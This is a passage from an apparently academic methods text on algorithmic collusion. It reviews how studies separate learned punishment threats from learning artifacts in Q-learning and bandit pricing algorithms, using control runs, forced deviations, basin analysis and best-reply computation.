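With this rule, two firms at 8.89 would soon leave that price, because the estimate for the next lower price would move towards 6.8 each period and pass 3.4 within a few periods. In the runs, all 100 synchronous pairs settled at 2.13 after about 105 periods. The asynchronous pairs took up to 4,600 periods and ended at a median of 8.34. Both versions started from the same kind of optimistic values, so the difference comes from the updating rule.

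Asker and colleagues found the same pattern with differentiated products and in a market where firms choose quantities. With identical products, a single synchronous firm brought an asynchronous rival's price down to 2.13 as well. Partial knowledge also lowered prices. Algorithms that knew only that demand falls as the price rises ended at prices between 2.03 and 3.84. Adding competitors weakened the artifact without any change to the algorithm. The share of runs that ended above the Nash price fell from 100 percent with two asynchronous firms to 71.5 percent with three, 19.9 percent with four and 0.1 percent with ten.

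Theory supports the comparison for simple games. Xu and Zhao prove that synchronous Q-learning always reaches the Nash price, from any starting values and without exploration, in a class of games where the seller with the lower price takes the whole market. These games have only one strict equilibrium. In games with several equilibria, synchronous updating can instead reduce competition. Xu and Zhao cite a 2023 study of online advertising auctions by Francesco Decarolis and co-authors, in which it made three unequal bidders compete less.

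This control is harder to interpret when the algorithms value future profit. Asker and colleagues also trained algorithms that remembered the last period's prices and had a discount factor of 0.95. The median price rose to 10, the monopoly price, with asynchronous learning and was 6.25 with synchronous learning, still far above the highest Nash price of 2.52. A synchronous algorithm can calculate what an undercut would earn now, but it has to estimate the profit that would follow. Those estimates may be out of date because they are for a state that no longer occurs. The price of 6.25 may therefore be sustained by a threat that the rival would carry out, or by outdated estimates.

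Asker and colleagues also conclude from the asynchronous runs that much of the price rise comes from something other than punishment, because the median price was 8.75 with memory but no weight on the future, against 10 with both. They are right that prices can reach 8.75 without punishment. But all of these runs started from optimistic values, and no price could go above 10. An artifact and a threat might each be enough to keep prices high, in which case subtracting one median from the other doesn't show how much each contributed.

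### Estimates that move together

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) showed that Q-learning without memory can fail to learn which action pays more, even with only two actions and random exploration at a constant rate. In its version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players each have $2 and can keep it or invest it in a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. If g is 1.8, the players get $3.60 each if both invest and $2.00 each if both keep their money. If only one invests, the investor gets $1.80 and the other has $3.80. Keeping the money pays 20 cents more, whatever the other player does.

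In their simulations each algorithm picks at random 10 percent of the time. Half of those random picks happen to be the action it prefers anyway, so it takes its preferred action in 95 percent of rounds and the other action in 5 percent. Play goes round in a cycle:

1. Both players invest. Now and then one of them keeps its money by chance and gets $3.80, which raises its estimate for keeping.
2. One player's estimate for keeping overtakes its estimate for investing, and it switches. The other now gets only $1.80 from investing and soon switches too.
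3. Both keep their money and get $2.00. They update the estimate for keeping in 95 percent of rounds, so it drops quickly. They update the estimate for investing in only 5 percent, so it stays close to what joint investment used to earn.
4. Investing soon has the higher estimate again for both players, and they return to it at almost the same time.

The players switch back together, so neither learns how badly investing does against a rival that keeps its money. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The players experiment independently, but their estimates become correlated because each player's payoff depends on what both do.

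To analyse the cycle, Banchio and Mantegazza made the learning steps so small that their average effect determines the path. They also gave both players the same starting estimates, so that a single point on a plane describes both. One axis shows the estimate for investing and the other the estimate for keeping, and the two are equal on the diagonal. Along one stretch of the diagonal, called the sliding region, the estimates move towards the line from both sides. When the estimate for investing is higher, lucky experiments raise the estimate for keeping, and when the estimate for keeping is higher, it falls fast while the one for investing barely moves. A point that reaches this stretch can't leave it and slides along the line until it comes to rest. The resting point corresponds to the cycle in the simulations. By their formula, the players invest about 99 percent of the time when g = 1.8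 and exploration is 10 percent.

The resting point on the line exists only if the exploration rate ε is below

$$\underline{\varepsilon}(g) = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}}.$$

At g = 1.8 the threshold is two-thirds, far more exploration than researchers normally use. One control is to raise exploration past the threshold and see whether cooperation disappears. Another is to update both estimates in every round. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that an algorithm which learns about all its actions at the same speed will learn a dominant strategy, as long as its opponents keep trying all of their own actions.

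Xu and Zhao found that the theory fits simulations less well outside its original settings. It predicts more cooperation when exploration is rarer, but cutting the exploration rate from 0.1 to 0.00001 reduced cooperation for values of g up to 1.6. Smaller learning steps should have brought the simulations closer to the theory, but they made cooperation harder to sustain. Xu and Zhao attribute this to chance, which drives the two players' estimates apart in a real run, whereas the theory keeps them identical. Once the players fall into mutual defection, they seldom get out. With a learning rate of 0.005 and very rare exploration, they eventually defected even at g = 1.87. Some coupling may therefore be temporary and disappear in a longer run.

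The cycle can also mislead anyone trying to diagnose collusion from a record of prices, because prices that collapse and recover look like a price war followed by a truce. Banchio and Mantegazza say that the outcome can't be told apart from that of a cartel that punishes cheating it can't observe directly. But the algorithms they study have no memory of what the other player did, so they can't be retaliating.

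### Algorithms that cannot see a rival

A bandit algorithm, which is simpler still, keeps the average payoff of each action it has taken and uses those averages to choose the next one. In *The Illusion of Collusion*, Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026) had pairs of these algorithms play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Neither algorithm had any information about its rival's choices or existence. Whether they reached the cooperative outcome depended on how they explored.

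The clearest case is the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, which never chooses at random. It adds a bonus to each action's average payoff, with larger bonuses for actions it has seldom tried, and takes the action with the highest total. Two identical copies that break ties in the same way make the same first choice, receive the same payoff, and continue to match in every later round. In the two-price market from earlier, they would only receive the profits from matching prices, 0.3375 for the high price and 0.2229 for the low one. Each copy's estimates would therefore favour the high price, although a firm that switched to the low price alone would earn 0.3679.

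Douglas and colleagues call the underlying quantity synchronicity: how often the rival matches an action when the agent takes it. If the rival matches either price with the same frequency s, the average profits of the high and low price in the two-price market approach

$$V_H = 0.3375\,s + 0.1180\,(1-s), \qquad V_L = 0.2229\,s + 0.3679\,(1-s).$$

The high price looks better whenever s is above about 0.69. If the rival's price were unrelated to the firm's own, the low price would look better whatever the rival did.

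Douglas and colleagues prove that identical deterministic bandits always end up cooperating. Pairs that keep exploring randomly at a constant rate never cooperate in the long run. Pairs whose random exploration fades away sometimes cooperate, depending on chance events early on, and most pricing simulations use this kind of fading schedule. A suitable control is therefore to give each algorithm its own source of randomness throughout the run. A small amount of randomness may not be enough, since they found that cooperation could survive small differences or random tie-breaking in otherwise deterministic algorithms.

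Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) had earlier found high prices among UCB algorithms in a pricing game. As Asker and colleagues summarise the mechanism, experiments with prices can make customers seem less sensitive to price than they are. This error can be large in the two-price market. If both firms move from the low price to the high price together, each firm's sales fall by 23 percent, from 0.471 to 0.365. If only one firm moves, its sales fall by 73 percent, to 0.128. A firm that ignores its rival and only ever sees joint changes will mistake the 23 percent fall for the effect of its own price. According to Douglas and colleagues, the result of Hansen, Misra and Pai is sensitive to noise in the profits. This suggests another control run, which adds independent noise to each firm's profits to see whether prices fall.

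### Taking away memory and patience

Each control so far targets one artifact, and an evaluator can't be sure of having thought of them all. A more general control makes punishment impossible by removing either the algorithms' memory or their patience (the weight they put on future profit). The competitive price is then the only equilibrium, so any price clearly above it must come from an artifact.

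Calvano and colleagues ran both versions in the market with a cost of 1 and a monopoly price of 2, averaging 1,000 simulations for each set of parameters:

| | Random exploration | Optimistic initialization |
|---|---|---|
| **No memory** | Price of about 1.07 | Price well above cost |
| **One-period memory, δ near 0** | Competitive price | High price |
| **One-period memory, high δ** | More than 80 percent of monopoly profit | High price |

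With optimistic initialization, prices hardly depended on whether punishment was possible, as one would expect of an artifact. With random exploration, high prices appeared only when the algorithms had both memory and patience. Calvano and colleagues also forced price cuts on the trained algorithms. They found punishment in the patient pairs trained with random exploration, but not in the optimistically initialized pairs that lacked memory or patience.

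At the stated rate, β = 4 × 10⁻⁴, exploration fades a hundred times faster than at the main value in the 2020 experiment, and each algorithm makes about 2,500 random choices in total. That is plenty for an algorithm without memory, whose table has 15 entries. But if the runs with memory used the same rate, each algorithm made fewer random choices than the 3,375 entries in its table. Insufficient exploration could then explain the results of those runs, which are the ones that look genuine.

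### Why prices can rise with patience

Prices in the random-exploration column also rise with δ. Learned threats would produce this pattern, but δ enters the Q-learning formula whether or not there is any threat to learn. Xu and Zhao first reported the effect in an earlier version of their paper, *On Mechanism Underlying Algorithmic Collusion* (2024). They switched memory off and used random exploration that faded over time. Prices were still high when δ was high, and fell to the competitive level as δ went to zero. In further runs with a small constant rate of exploration, the algorithms settled on the competitive price when δ was below about 0.75.

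Their explanation starts from the update rule, which adds δ times the highest estimate in the table to the period's profit. Suppose two firms without costs share a market of size 1 at a price of 1. Each earns 0.5 per period, and at δ = 0.9 its estimate for that price is 0.5/0.1 = 5. Now one firm experiments with a price of 0.2. It wins the whole market and earns 0.2, so its estimate for 0.2 moves towards

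$$0.2 + 0.9 \times 5 = 4.7.$$

Charging 0.2 forever would be worth at most 0.2/0.1 = 2. The 4.7 is a fair estimate for charging 0.2 once and then returning to a price of 1, but far too high for a firm that keeps charging 0.2. At δ = 0 the estimate would move towards 0.2, which is exactly what the price earns.

These inflated estimates interrupt the usual undercutting. Normally one firm undercuts, the other loses its sales and undercuts in turn, and prices fall towards the competitive level. But if a firm moves to a low price with an inflated estimate, it wins the market and still earns less than estimated. The estimate drops, and both firms jump back to higher prices. If they land on the same high price when exploration has nearly ended, they stay there. Observers would see rounds of undercutting followed by a recovery in prices, even though the algorithms have no memory.

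Xu and Zhao also prove that this can't last indefinitely in their class of games. If the algorithms keep exploring at a constant but very small rate, they spend nearly all their time at the Nash price in the long run. Each round of undercutting lowers some of the inflated estimates, while further experiments with low prices raise them again. They model this as a random walk of L steps to the Nash price, where an experiment moves the firms a step closer with probability p and a step back with probability q. The expected number of experiments needed to reach the Nash price grows roughly in proportion to L if p is larger than q, and exponentially if q is larger. With L = 30, for instance, their formula gives about 270 experiments for p = 0.4 and q = 0.3, and about 224,000 if p and q are swapped.

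A higher δ makes the walk longer and shifts the balance towards steps back. When both firms explore at random, the time to reach the Nash price therefore grows very rapidly with δ, and some of Xu and Zhao's parameter settings would have needed more than ten billion periods. If δ is high, a price that stays high through a much longer run is not good evidence of a threat.

A more practical control changes what the algorithms explore. Xu and Zhao stopped one of the two firms from trying prices that would earn less than its current price, given the rival's current price. This was enough for the pair to reach the Nash price in a manageable time. They also report a related result by Xavier Lambin, in which prices became competitive when an incumbent firm finished exploring before a competitor arrived. These results concern algorithms without memory. They show that δ can raise prices through inflated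 estimates, but not that it does so in the 2020 experiment, where the algorithms had memory.

### What the controls can establish

To separate a threat from inflated estimates, the evaluator should keep δ high and remove only memory. Both runs then have inflated estimates, but a threat is possible only in the run with memory. Calvano and colleagues' run without memory would provide this comparison if it used a high δ, but their paper does not give the δ for that run. If δ was high, a price of 1.07 would show that inflated estimates were not enough to raise prices at those settings, but a run with a low δ would not test the effect of inflation.

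The control run has to remove all memory of past prices, not just the rival's, because Courthoud's self-punishing algorithms keep prices high without reacting to the rival. Removing memory also shrinks the table from 3,375 entries to 15, so the algorithm tries each entry far more often. If prices then fall, the cause may be the loss of the threat of punishment or better exploration. An evaluator could keep the table at its original size by replacing the past prices with a label drawn at random from 225 possibilities in each period. The algorithm would then have nothing in its state to base a punishment on.

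If prices stay high without memory, threats aren't necessary for high prices in that market with that algorithm. The algorithm might still have learned a threat in the original runs, where it had memory. If prices fall to the competitive level without memory, the artifacts that remain in the control run are too weak to raise prices alone. That makes a learned threat more likely, but memory can also add artifacts, such as states the algorithm has rarely visited.

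Every control run trains new algorithms, so its result applies to the set-up, not to any particular pair of algorithms. An average over 1,000 runs can hide a mix of pairs with and without effective punishments, like the mix Frick found.

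## Forcing a deviation and reading the response

A researcher can test what a trained pair has learned by making one firm undercut the other and recording the prices both policies set next. Economists call these prices an impulse response. Much of the evidence that pricing algorithms punish each other comes from this test.

### Running the test

1. Switch off learning and exploration in both algorithms. If learning stayed on, the forced price would change the tables, and the response would mix old learning with new. Frick's algorithms draw each price from a distribution, so he also made them charge its mean.
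2. Let the frozen policies play until they settle, either on constant prices or on a cycle.
3. Override one firm's price for one period. The usual choice is the static best response, the price that earns the most in that period against the rival's current price. The rival picks its price at the same moment, so it cannot react until the next period.
4. Return control to the firm's own policy and record both prices until some pair of prices comes up a second time. Policies that remember only one period must repeat themselves from then on.
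5. Compare the firm's discounted profit with what it would have earned undisturbed:

$$G = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \delta^k\left(\pi_k^{\text{forced}} - \pi_k^{\text{undisturbed}}\right)$$

6. Repeat all this with the other firm, with cuts of other sizes, with price rises, and with deviations that last several periods.

In the formula, k counts periods from the forced price, and a negative G means the deviation lost money. If a pair settles on a cycle, the evaluator should start the undercut from each point of the cycle in turn. The pair may rejoin its cycle one step out of phase. The two profit streams then differ forever, but the difference repeats, so the evaluator can still add it up exactly.

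A firm can gain little by undercutting its rival for one period. Suppose both firms charge 1.775, so each earns 0.322 per period. The demand formula gives a static best response of about 1.60, which earns 0.353. The undercut therefore gains at most 0.031, which is half a percent of the firm's discounted profit at δ = 0.95. If both firms charged the monopoly price, the gain would still be at most about 1 percent.

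Frick found that profitable deviations typically gained a few hundredths of a percent. Gains that small are not evidence that the rival's response removed most of the benefit. The average profit gain (Δ) in his runs was about 0.30, and if two firms share a price that produces this Δ, an undercut that the rival completely ignores adds only about 0.05 percent to discounted profit.

The result also depends on the discount factor δ. Q-learning has one built in, but Frick's algorithms maximise average profit per period and have none. He evaluated their deviations at δ = 0.95 to match the 2020 experiment, and he points out that a lower value would make more deviations look profitable.

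### The price war in the 2020 experiment

Calvano and colleagues ran the test on all 1,000 sessions of their main experiment. On average, the rival responded to the undercut by lowering its own price, and both prices then rose again. In most cases they returned to their old level after five to seven periods.

When both firms had settled on 1.78, the most common shared price, and one was forced to undercut, the rival cut its own price by about 13 percent, to roughly 1.54, whether the undercut was large or small. The firm that had undercut then raised its price after a large forced cut and lowered it further after a small one, ending up on average just above its rival's price. Its discounted profit fell by 3 to 4 percent, several times what it stood to gain.

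Deviations lost money in more than 95 percent of cases. That figure covers sessions in which both firms had settled on the same price. For the full set of sessions, the online appendix by Calvano and colleagues gives 93.6 percent for an undercut to the static best response. It also reports the same test in other markets:

| Market | Rival's price cut in the next period | Share of undercuts that lost money | Average length of the price war |
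|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms | 12.7% | 93.6% | 5.7 periods |
| Three firms | 7.8% | 88.2% | 11.7 periods |
| Four firms | 8.0% | 89.9% | 18.4 periods |
| Two firms, with a third entering and leaving at random | Under 1% | 43–45% | 9.6–9.8 periods |

In the last of these markets, rivals barely reacted and most undercuts were profitable, although the average profit gain was still 0.57 to 0.58. The test therefore doesn't find punishment in every market with high profits. Frick found a similar result with a different algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, which passed a profit gain of 0.80 within about 5,000 periods by charging high prices unconditionally.

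Calvano and colleagues considered whether their pairs of pricing algorithms might simply drift back to a resting point after any disturbance. They argue against this because, after a small forced price cut, both algorithms charged even less than the forced price before recovering, which they call overshooting. They say a punishment would push prices further down first, which a mechanical return to rest would not do.

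This argument assumes that prices should return directly after a deviation. Q-learning treats prices as unordered labels, as Frick notes, so nothing in the algorithm favours 1.74 as a step towards 1.78, and a pair can pass through any prices on its way back.

The size of the rival's price cut is also weaker evidence of strategy than it appears. In about three-quarters of the sessions in Calvano and colleagues' table of responses, the firms start from a shared price between 1.70 and 1.85. Across these sessions, the rival's average next price works out at between 1.53 and 1.58 for every starting price and size of undercut. Den Boer and colleagues calculated that 1.58 is also the best price in every state against an opponent that chooses at random, which is the kind of opponent each algorithm faces early in training. The cut may therefore partly reflect estimates from that period, for states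 the rival has rarely visited since.

Calvano and colleagues partly answer this. Random exploration updates each entry about 20 times, which removes nearly all trace of its starting value. But by the exploration formula, the rival was also choosing at random about three-quarters of the time during those updates. Estimates left over from that period still can't explain the recovery. If the firms charged 1.58 in every state except the one they had settled in, a single disturbance would leave them at 1.58 forever, so training must have produced the climb back.

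The same regularity weakens another of their arguments. Across their combinations of α and β, the rival's percentage cut correlates strongly with the profit gain (0.76), and they take this as one more sign of genuine collusion. But if the rival tends to cut its price to about 1.55, a higher starting price makes the percentage cut larger, whether or not the cut is a punishment.

### Averages and one-sided tests

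Den Boer and colleagues object that most of the 2020 evidence consists of averages. If half the rivals cut their price from 1.78 to 1.47 and the other half did nothing, the average would be about 1.62, a moderate cut that no rival had made. Calvano and colleagues also plotted the spread of prices in each period, but den Boer and colleagues reply that many different zigzag paths could fit inside that spread.

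Lopes de Moraes and De Losso have since replicated the 2020 market and counted the pairs that show the price pattern. The rival's price fell after an undercut in 1,013 of 1,024 pairs, and both prices returned to their old path in 1,006 (98.2 percent). So for Q-learning in this market, the average pattern describes nearly every pair.

Frick's results vary more from run to run. His plot of the average response includes only the sessions in which the undercut lost money, which favours runs with a punishing response. His box plots show that the price war is common to those sessions. He also found punishments in about 20 percent of the simulations where deviating was profitable, but these were too weak to deter deviation.

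An unprofitable undercut isn't enough to establish a threat. After 10,000 periods of training in Frick's study, when prices were still close to the Nash level, 41 percent of the tested undercuts lost money, compared with 36 percent at the end, when prices were higher. An undercut near the Nash price gains almost nothing, so even a small later loss makes it unprofitable.

Even a single run with the full pattern can mislead, as Den Boer and colleagues show with a two-price counterexample. Firm 1 plays CCDC and firm 2 plays CDCC. Both firms start at the high price, C, and the table lists firm 1's price first.

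| Period | Firm 1 undercuts | Firm 2 undercuts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | C, C | C, C |
| 1 | D, C | C, D |
| 2 | D, D | C, C |
| 3 | C, C | C, C |

When Firm 1 undercuts, it gains T − R = 0.0304 in period 1 and loses R − P = 0.1146 in period 2, so undercutting loses money whenever δ is above 0.0304/0.1146 ≈ 0.2653. Firm 1 doesn't respond when Firm 2 undercuts, so Firm 2 gains every time and the pair is not an equilibrium.

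The two-price game has only 256 possible pairs of policies, few enough to count how much testing both firms helps. Sixteen of the pairs return to joint high pricing from every state. In 8 of those 16, firm 2 responds when firm 1 undercuts, and the undercut loses money at δ = 0.95. Only 3 of the 8 also pass when firm 2 undercuts. One is win-stay-lose-shift against itself, and the other two are win-stay-lose-shift against CDCC, one for each way of assigning the two policies to the firms. In all three, neither firm can gain by changing its policy once prices have settled, so by that standard testing both firms removes every false positive among the 16. A game with fifteen prices, however, offers many more ways to deviate.

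The loss after an undercut can also come from the undercutting firm's own policy. Suppose both firms charge 1.775 and firm 1 undercuts to 1.60. Firm 2 does not respond, but firm 1's own table then makes it charge 1.97 for a period before it returns to 1.775. Firm 1 gains 0.031 from the undercut and loses 0.084 from charging 1.97. The test would record an unprofitable deviation followed by a return to the old price, even though firm 2 did not punish the undercut. An evaluator should therefore look at the rival's prices separately from the total profit.

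Researchers can also test longer deviations. Calvano and colleagues forced one firm to charge the Nash price for five periods and saw a price path of much the same shape. Frick repeated each unprofitable undercut for five periods, and 83 percent remained unprofitable. Den Boer and colleagues would also test permanent price cuts and increases, because a firm looking for profit has no reason to stop deviating after a fixed number of periods.

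### Price rises also set off price wars

A firm that raises its price above the settled level helps its rival. If both firms charge 1.775 and one moves to 1.925 for a period, its profit falls from 0.322 to 0.260, while its rival's rises to 0.396. This loss discourages the move without any threat. Yet Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, observed aggressive price wars after price rises as well.

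They also found that algorithms can settle on outcomes worse for the firms than the Nash price and punish departures from those outcomes. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's description of this result, the algorithms punished moves up towards the Nash price when the price grid extended further below it. Such punishment would keep both firms earning less than under ordinary competition.

Calvano and colleagues (2023) replied that price wars after price rises are still part of genuine collusion. Grim trigger punishes any departure from the agreed prices, including an upward one. Calvano and colleagues still call it puzzling that algorithms would learn this by trial and error. Epivent and Lambin accept that the behaviour can occur in equilibrium and, according to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, also note that it has no counterpart in documented human collusion.

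The reply is correct that a price war after a price rise doesn't rule out a threat. But if the rival cuts its price after almost any disturbance, its price cut after an undercut is no longer specific evidence that it has learned to deter undercutting. The below-Nash results support the same conclusion, since a response that protects unprofitable prices can't have arisen because it protects profits.

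The direction of the move may still make a small difference. In the 2020 appendix, an average policy for sessions that settled on 1.78 responds more mildly to upward moves than to large cuts. In Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's pairs, the rival's price fell by about 0.30 after an undercut and about 0.27 after a rise. They conclude that nothing in the response encodes the direction of the move, which is a little too strong for these numbers, though the two responses are much more alike than different.

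### Why prices return

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso studied how much the return to the old price proves. They trained 1,024 pairs for two million periods each on the grid of the 2020 experiment and then froze the tables. They tested each pair from ten random starting states, once with an undercut to the static best response and once with a rise to the monopoly price. They recorded prices from five periods before the forced move to 40 periods after it.

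The undercut reproduced the 2020 result. The rival's price dropped from an average of 1.775 to about the Nash level, and prices took 4.7 periods on average to return. The undercut lost money in 946 pairs (92 percent). On average, the firm gained 0.035 in the first period and then lost 0.208 in discounted profit, for a net loss of 0.173, or about 2.7 percent of its total profit at a steady price of 1.775. In the other 78 pairs, the rival responded too mildly to cancel the gain. After a price rise, the rival's price fell below its starting level in 960 pairs, to about 1.51 on average, and then recovered in the same way.

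To explain why such different moves had such similar results, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso looked at where each pair goes from every possible state. With frozen policies, last period's two prices determine the next two, so each of the 225 states leads to exactly one state, which may be itself. Because the number of states is finite, play must eventually revisit one, and from then on it repeats.

An attractor is the state or cycle on which play ends up, and its basin is the set of all states that lead to it. A forced deviation moves the pair to a different state, and play returns to the old prices if that state lies in the same basin. If one basin covers all 225 states, the pair returns after every possible disturbance.

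The two-price game shows how little this reveals about threats. Each row below gives the same policy to both firms.

| Policy of both firms | Attractors | After firm 1 undercuts once | Would undercutting forever pay at δ = 0.95? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCCC | One: both high | Both high again at once | Yes |
| Win-stay-lose-shift (CDDC) | One: both high | Both low for a period, then both high | No |
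| Grim trigger (CDDD) | Two: both high or both low | Both low forever | No |
| Copying the rival (CDCD) | Three: both high, both low or taking turns | The firms take turns undercutting | No |

A test that looked only for a return to the high price would pass two CCCC firms, which always return to it but never punish a deviation. It would fail two grim-trigger firms because they never return, even though their threat is effective.

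Frick found an intermediate case in one run he examined in detail. The pair of policies had two resting points, one at a high price and one close to the Nash price. After a small deviation, the pair climbed back to the high price, but after a large one it moved to the lower price and stayed there. A researcher who forced only small deviations would have missed this lasting drop in price.

Of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's 1,024 pairs, 914 (89 percent) had a single attractor whose basin covered all 225 states. Such a pair must return to its old prices after a price rise as well as after an undercut. Calvano and colleagues similarly reported that 92 percent of sessions in their 2020 experiment returned to the long-run prices from every state. They took this as a sign that the algorithms had learned to restart cooperation even after both firms had deviated.

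The explanation for why pairs learn to recover is plausible. Both firms keep choosing prices at random during training, so any arrangement that one stray price could destroy would soon disappear. But this argument applies to any high-price arrangement, whether it rests on a threat or on a failure to learn that undercutting pays.

Some returns also happen by chance. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled 1,024 pairs of tables with random numbers and gave them the same test. These untrained pairs returned to their earlier prices in 70.4 percent of 5,120 trials, compared with 99.2 percent for trained pairs. The rate for random tables is high because in a random map, where each state leads to a state picked at random, two randomly chosen states share a basin about two times in three.

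A return is therefore only 1.4 times as common in trained pairs as in random ones, so it is weak evidence of any learning at all. A failure to return is more informative, because it happened in about 30 percent of the random trials and less than 1 percent of the trained ones.

Training did change how pairs return. Trained pairs took 5.1 periods on average to return, while random pairs took 14.1. 94 percent of trained pairs' returns ended at a price index above 0.3, compared with 68 percent for random pairs. The fall in price before the return is also too large to be explained by random pricing. Prices picked at random from the grid average 1.70, less than 0.08 below 1.775, but the trained rivals cut their price by 0.303.

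Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that a basin, not a trigger rule, produces the return. Ruling out a trigger rule goes too far. Two win-stay-lose-shift firms also have a single attractor, reached from every state, and they are the clearest example of a working reward-punishment scheme in the two-price game. A single basin makes the return useless as evidence for a threat, but it isn't evidence against one. Their case against deterrence depends more on a separate calculation showing that the best possible deviation was usually profitable.

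To check whether a table of this size could hold a punishment rule, they also wrote one by hand. It charges the Nash price if the rival's last price was below a threshold and the high price otherwise. Against a scripted rival that undercut for five periods, it charged the Nash price for exactly five periods and then returned to the high price. By design, it would not respond to a price rise. So the table can hold a rule that distinguishes a price cut from a price rise, but training did not produce one.

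However, the hand-written rule is not a complete scheme. If both firms used it, they would behave like the copying pair in the table above. After one undercut, they would take turns punishing each other and never return to joint high prices. A punishment rule that looks sensible against a scripted rival can work badly when both firms use it, so an evaluator should also test each rule against a copy of itself.

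During training, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso restarted play from random prices every 10,000 periods, which could have widened the basins by forcing the algorithms to deal with more unusual states. The restarts probably didn't matter much, because Calvano and colleagues found almost as many all-covering basins without them. Five further pairs, trained without restarts until their policies had stabilised, also showed the cut and the recovery. However, the study used only one type of algorithm and one specification of demand, and the argument that play must eventually repeat a state exactly applies only to a finite price grid.

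### What a convincing result would look like

An evaluator should write down a definition of punishment before running the test and report how many pairs meet it. The definition should apply to both firms in a pair, since one unresponsive firm is enough to make undercutting worthwhile. It shouldn't require a return to the old price, because that would exclude grim trigger.

The evaluator can then test whether the rival's response causes the loss by calculating the undercutting firm's profit twice, keeping that firm's prices the same. In one calculation the rival follows its frozen policy, and in the other it stays at its old price. If the undercut is profitable when the rival stays at its old price but loses money when the rival follows its policy, the response causes the loss. If it loses money in both, the firm's own later prices are enough to explain the loss.

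Old estimates from early training need a separate control, because random tables don't contain them. One option is to save copies of the tables while both algorithms still choose most prices at random, and force the same undercut on those copies. At that stage a firm has little chance to learn an effective threat. If the saved policies also cut to about 1.55, that part of the response probably isn't a punishment. A learned response is more likely if the cut appears only later, once the rival has become predictable.

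The most persuasive pattern would be for the rival to respond more severely to undercuts that gain more, keep responding for as long as the undercutting lasts, and ignore price rises. A basin alone would not be expected to produce this pattern. Few published results show it. In the 2020 experiment, the size of the undercut had only a small and unsystematic effect on the rival's first response, and the price wars after price rises are hard to reconcile with a rule aimed at undercutting. A cruder rule such as grim trigger could still be an effective threat without any of these features, so a pair does not fail the test just because it lacks them.

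Even a pair with all of these features has passed the test only for the deviations that someone forced. With fifteen prices to choose from, a firm can follow 759,375 different price plans over five periods and about 577 billion over ten, so testing every plan soon becomes impractical.

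## Working out whether any deviation would pay

An evaluator can check every deviation at once instead of forcing those price plans one by one. A frozen rival follows a fixed rule, so its responses are fully predictable and the other firm can treat it as part of the market, like the demand formula. That leaves a single decision-maker looking for the most profitable sequence of prices. Dynamic programming solves this problem exactly, and the solution covers deviations of any length and any mix of prices.

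### Solving for the best reply

Write σ(s) for the price that the rival's frozen policy charges in state s. If the firm charges a in that state, the next state is the pair (a, σ(s)). Let V(s) be the most that the firm can earn from state s onwards, with later profits discounted. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = \max_a \left[\pi(a, \sigma(s)) + \delta\, V(a, \sigma(s))\right]$$

The value of a state is this period's profit plus the discounted value of the state that follows, at whichever price makes the sum largest. With fifteen prices there are 225 such equations, one per state, and a computer solves them in a moment:

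1. Work out W(s), what the firm earns from each state if it keeps to its own frozen policy. The equation is the same but has no maximum, because the policy already fixes the firm's price.
2. Set V to zero in every state, compute the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for all 225 states, and use the results as the new V.
3. Repeat step 2. At δ = 0.95 each sweep removes at least 5 percent of the remaining error, so 500 sweeps shrink it more than 100-billion-fold.
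4. Compare V and W in the state s₀ where the pair has settled. The best-response gain is

$$g = \frac{V(s_0) - W(s_0)}{W(s_0)}.$$

5. Do the same for the other firm.

If both gains are zero, neither firm can profit from any change of policy, given where prices have settled. If V equals W in all 225 states for both firms, the policies also meet a stricter standard: each is a best reply to the other from every state. A longer memory wouldn't help the deviating firm, because the rival reacts only to last period's prices.

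The two-price game is small enough to solve by hand. A win-stay-lose-shift rival reacts only to whether the last two prices matched, so the four states reduce to two:

$$V_{\text{same}} = \max\left[R + \delta V_{\text{same}},\; T + \delta V_{\text{diff}}\right]$$

$$V_{\text{diff}} = \max\left[S + \delta V_{\text{diff}},\; P + \delta V_{\text{same}}\right]$$

Suppose the firm plays win-stay-lose-shift too. Staying at the high price is worth 0.3375/0.05 = 6.75. After a mismatch, the firm charges the low price once and then returns to the high one, which is worth 0.2229 + 0.95 × 6.75 = 6.64. Undercutting once from the high price is worth 0.3679 + 0.95 × 6.64 = 6.67, a little less than staying. Charging the high price instead of the low one after a mismatch is worth only 6.42. Neither deviation is profitable, so these values solve both equations and the firm is already playing a best reply.

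Permanent undercutting would be much worse. The rival would alternate between the high and the low price, so the firm would collect T, P, T, P and so on, worth (T + δP)/(1 − δ²) = 5.95. Against a rival that always charges the high price, however, the firm would collect T forever, worth 7.36, which is 9 percent more than staying.

The same comparison shows how patient a firm must be for a threat to work. Against win-stay-lose-shift, the threshold is the δ of 0.2653 worked out earlier, which is (T − R)/(R − P). After one undercut against grim trigger, the firm can do no better than P per period. Staying is at least as good when

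$$\frac{R}{1-\delta} \ge T + \frac{\delta P}{1-\delta}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \delta \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P} = \frac{0.0304}{0.1450} = 0.2097.$$

The threshold for grim trigger is lower because its punishment never ends. These two thresholds are the ε = 0 case of the conditions Den Boer and colleagues derive for a rival that still picks a random price with probability ε.

### Changing one price at a time

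Checking win-stay-lose-shift took only one comparison per state, even though the firm has infinitely many price plans. This is enough because of the one-shot deviation principle, under which a policy is a best reply from every state exactly when the firm cannot gain in any state by changing one price and then returning to the policy.

To see why, suppose that some long plan beats the policy. Discounting makes distant profits negligible, so a version of the plan that returns to the policy after enough periods also beats the policy. Consider the last deviation in that shortened plan. If it pays in the state where it happens, it is a profitable one-shot deviation. If it doesn't, the firm can drop it without being worse off, and the same check applies to the last remaining deviation. A plan with no deviations left cannot beat the policy, so at least one single change must have paid.

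In the fifteen-price market, this means comparing 14 alternative prices in each of 225 states, or 3,150 comparisons per firm. The evaluator has to include states the pair never visits, because a profitable single change may exist only in a state that is reached after a deviation.

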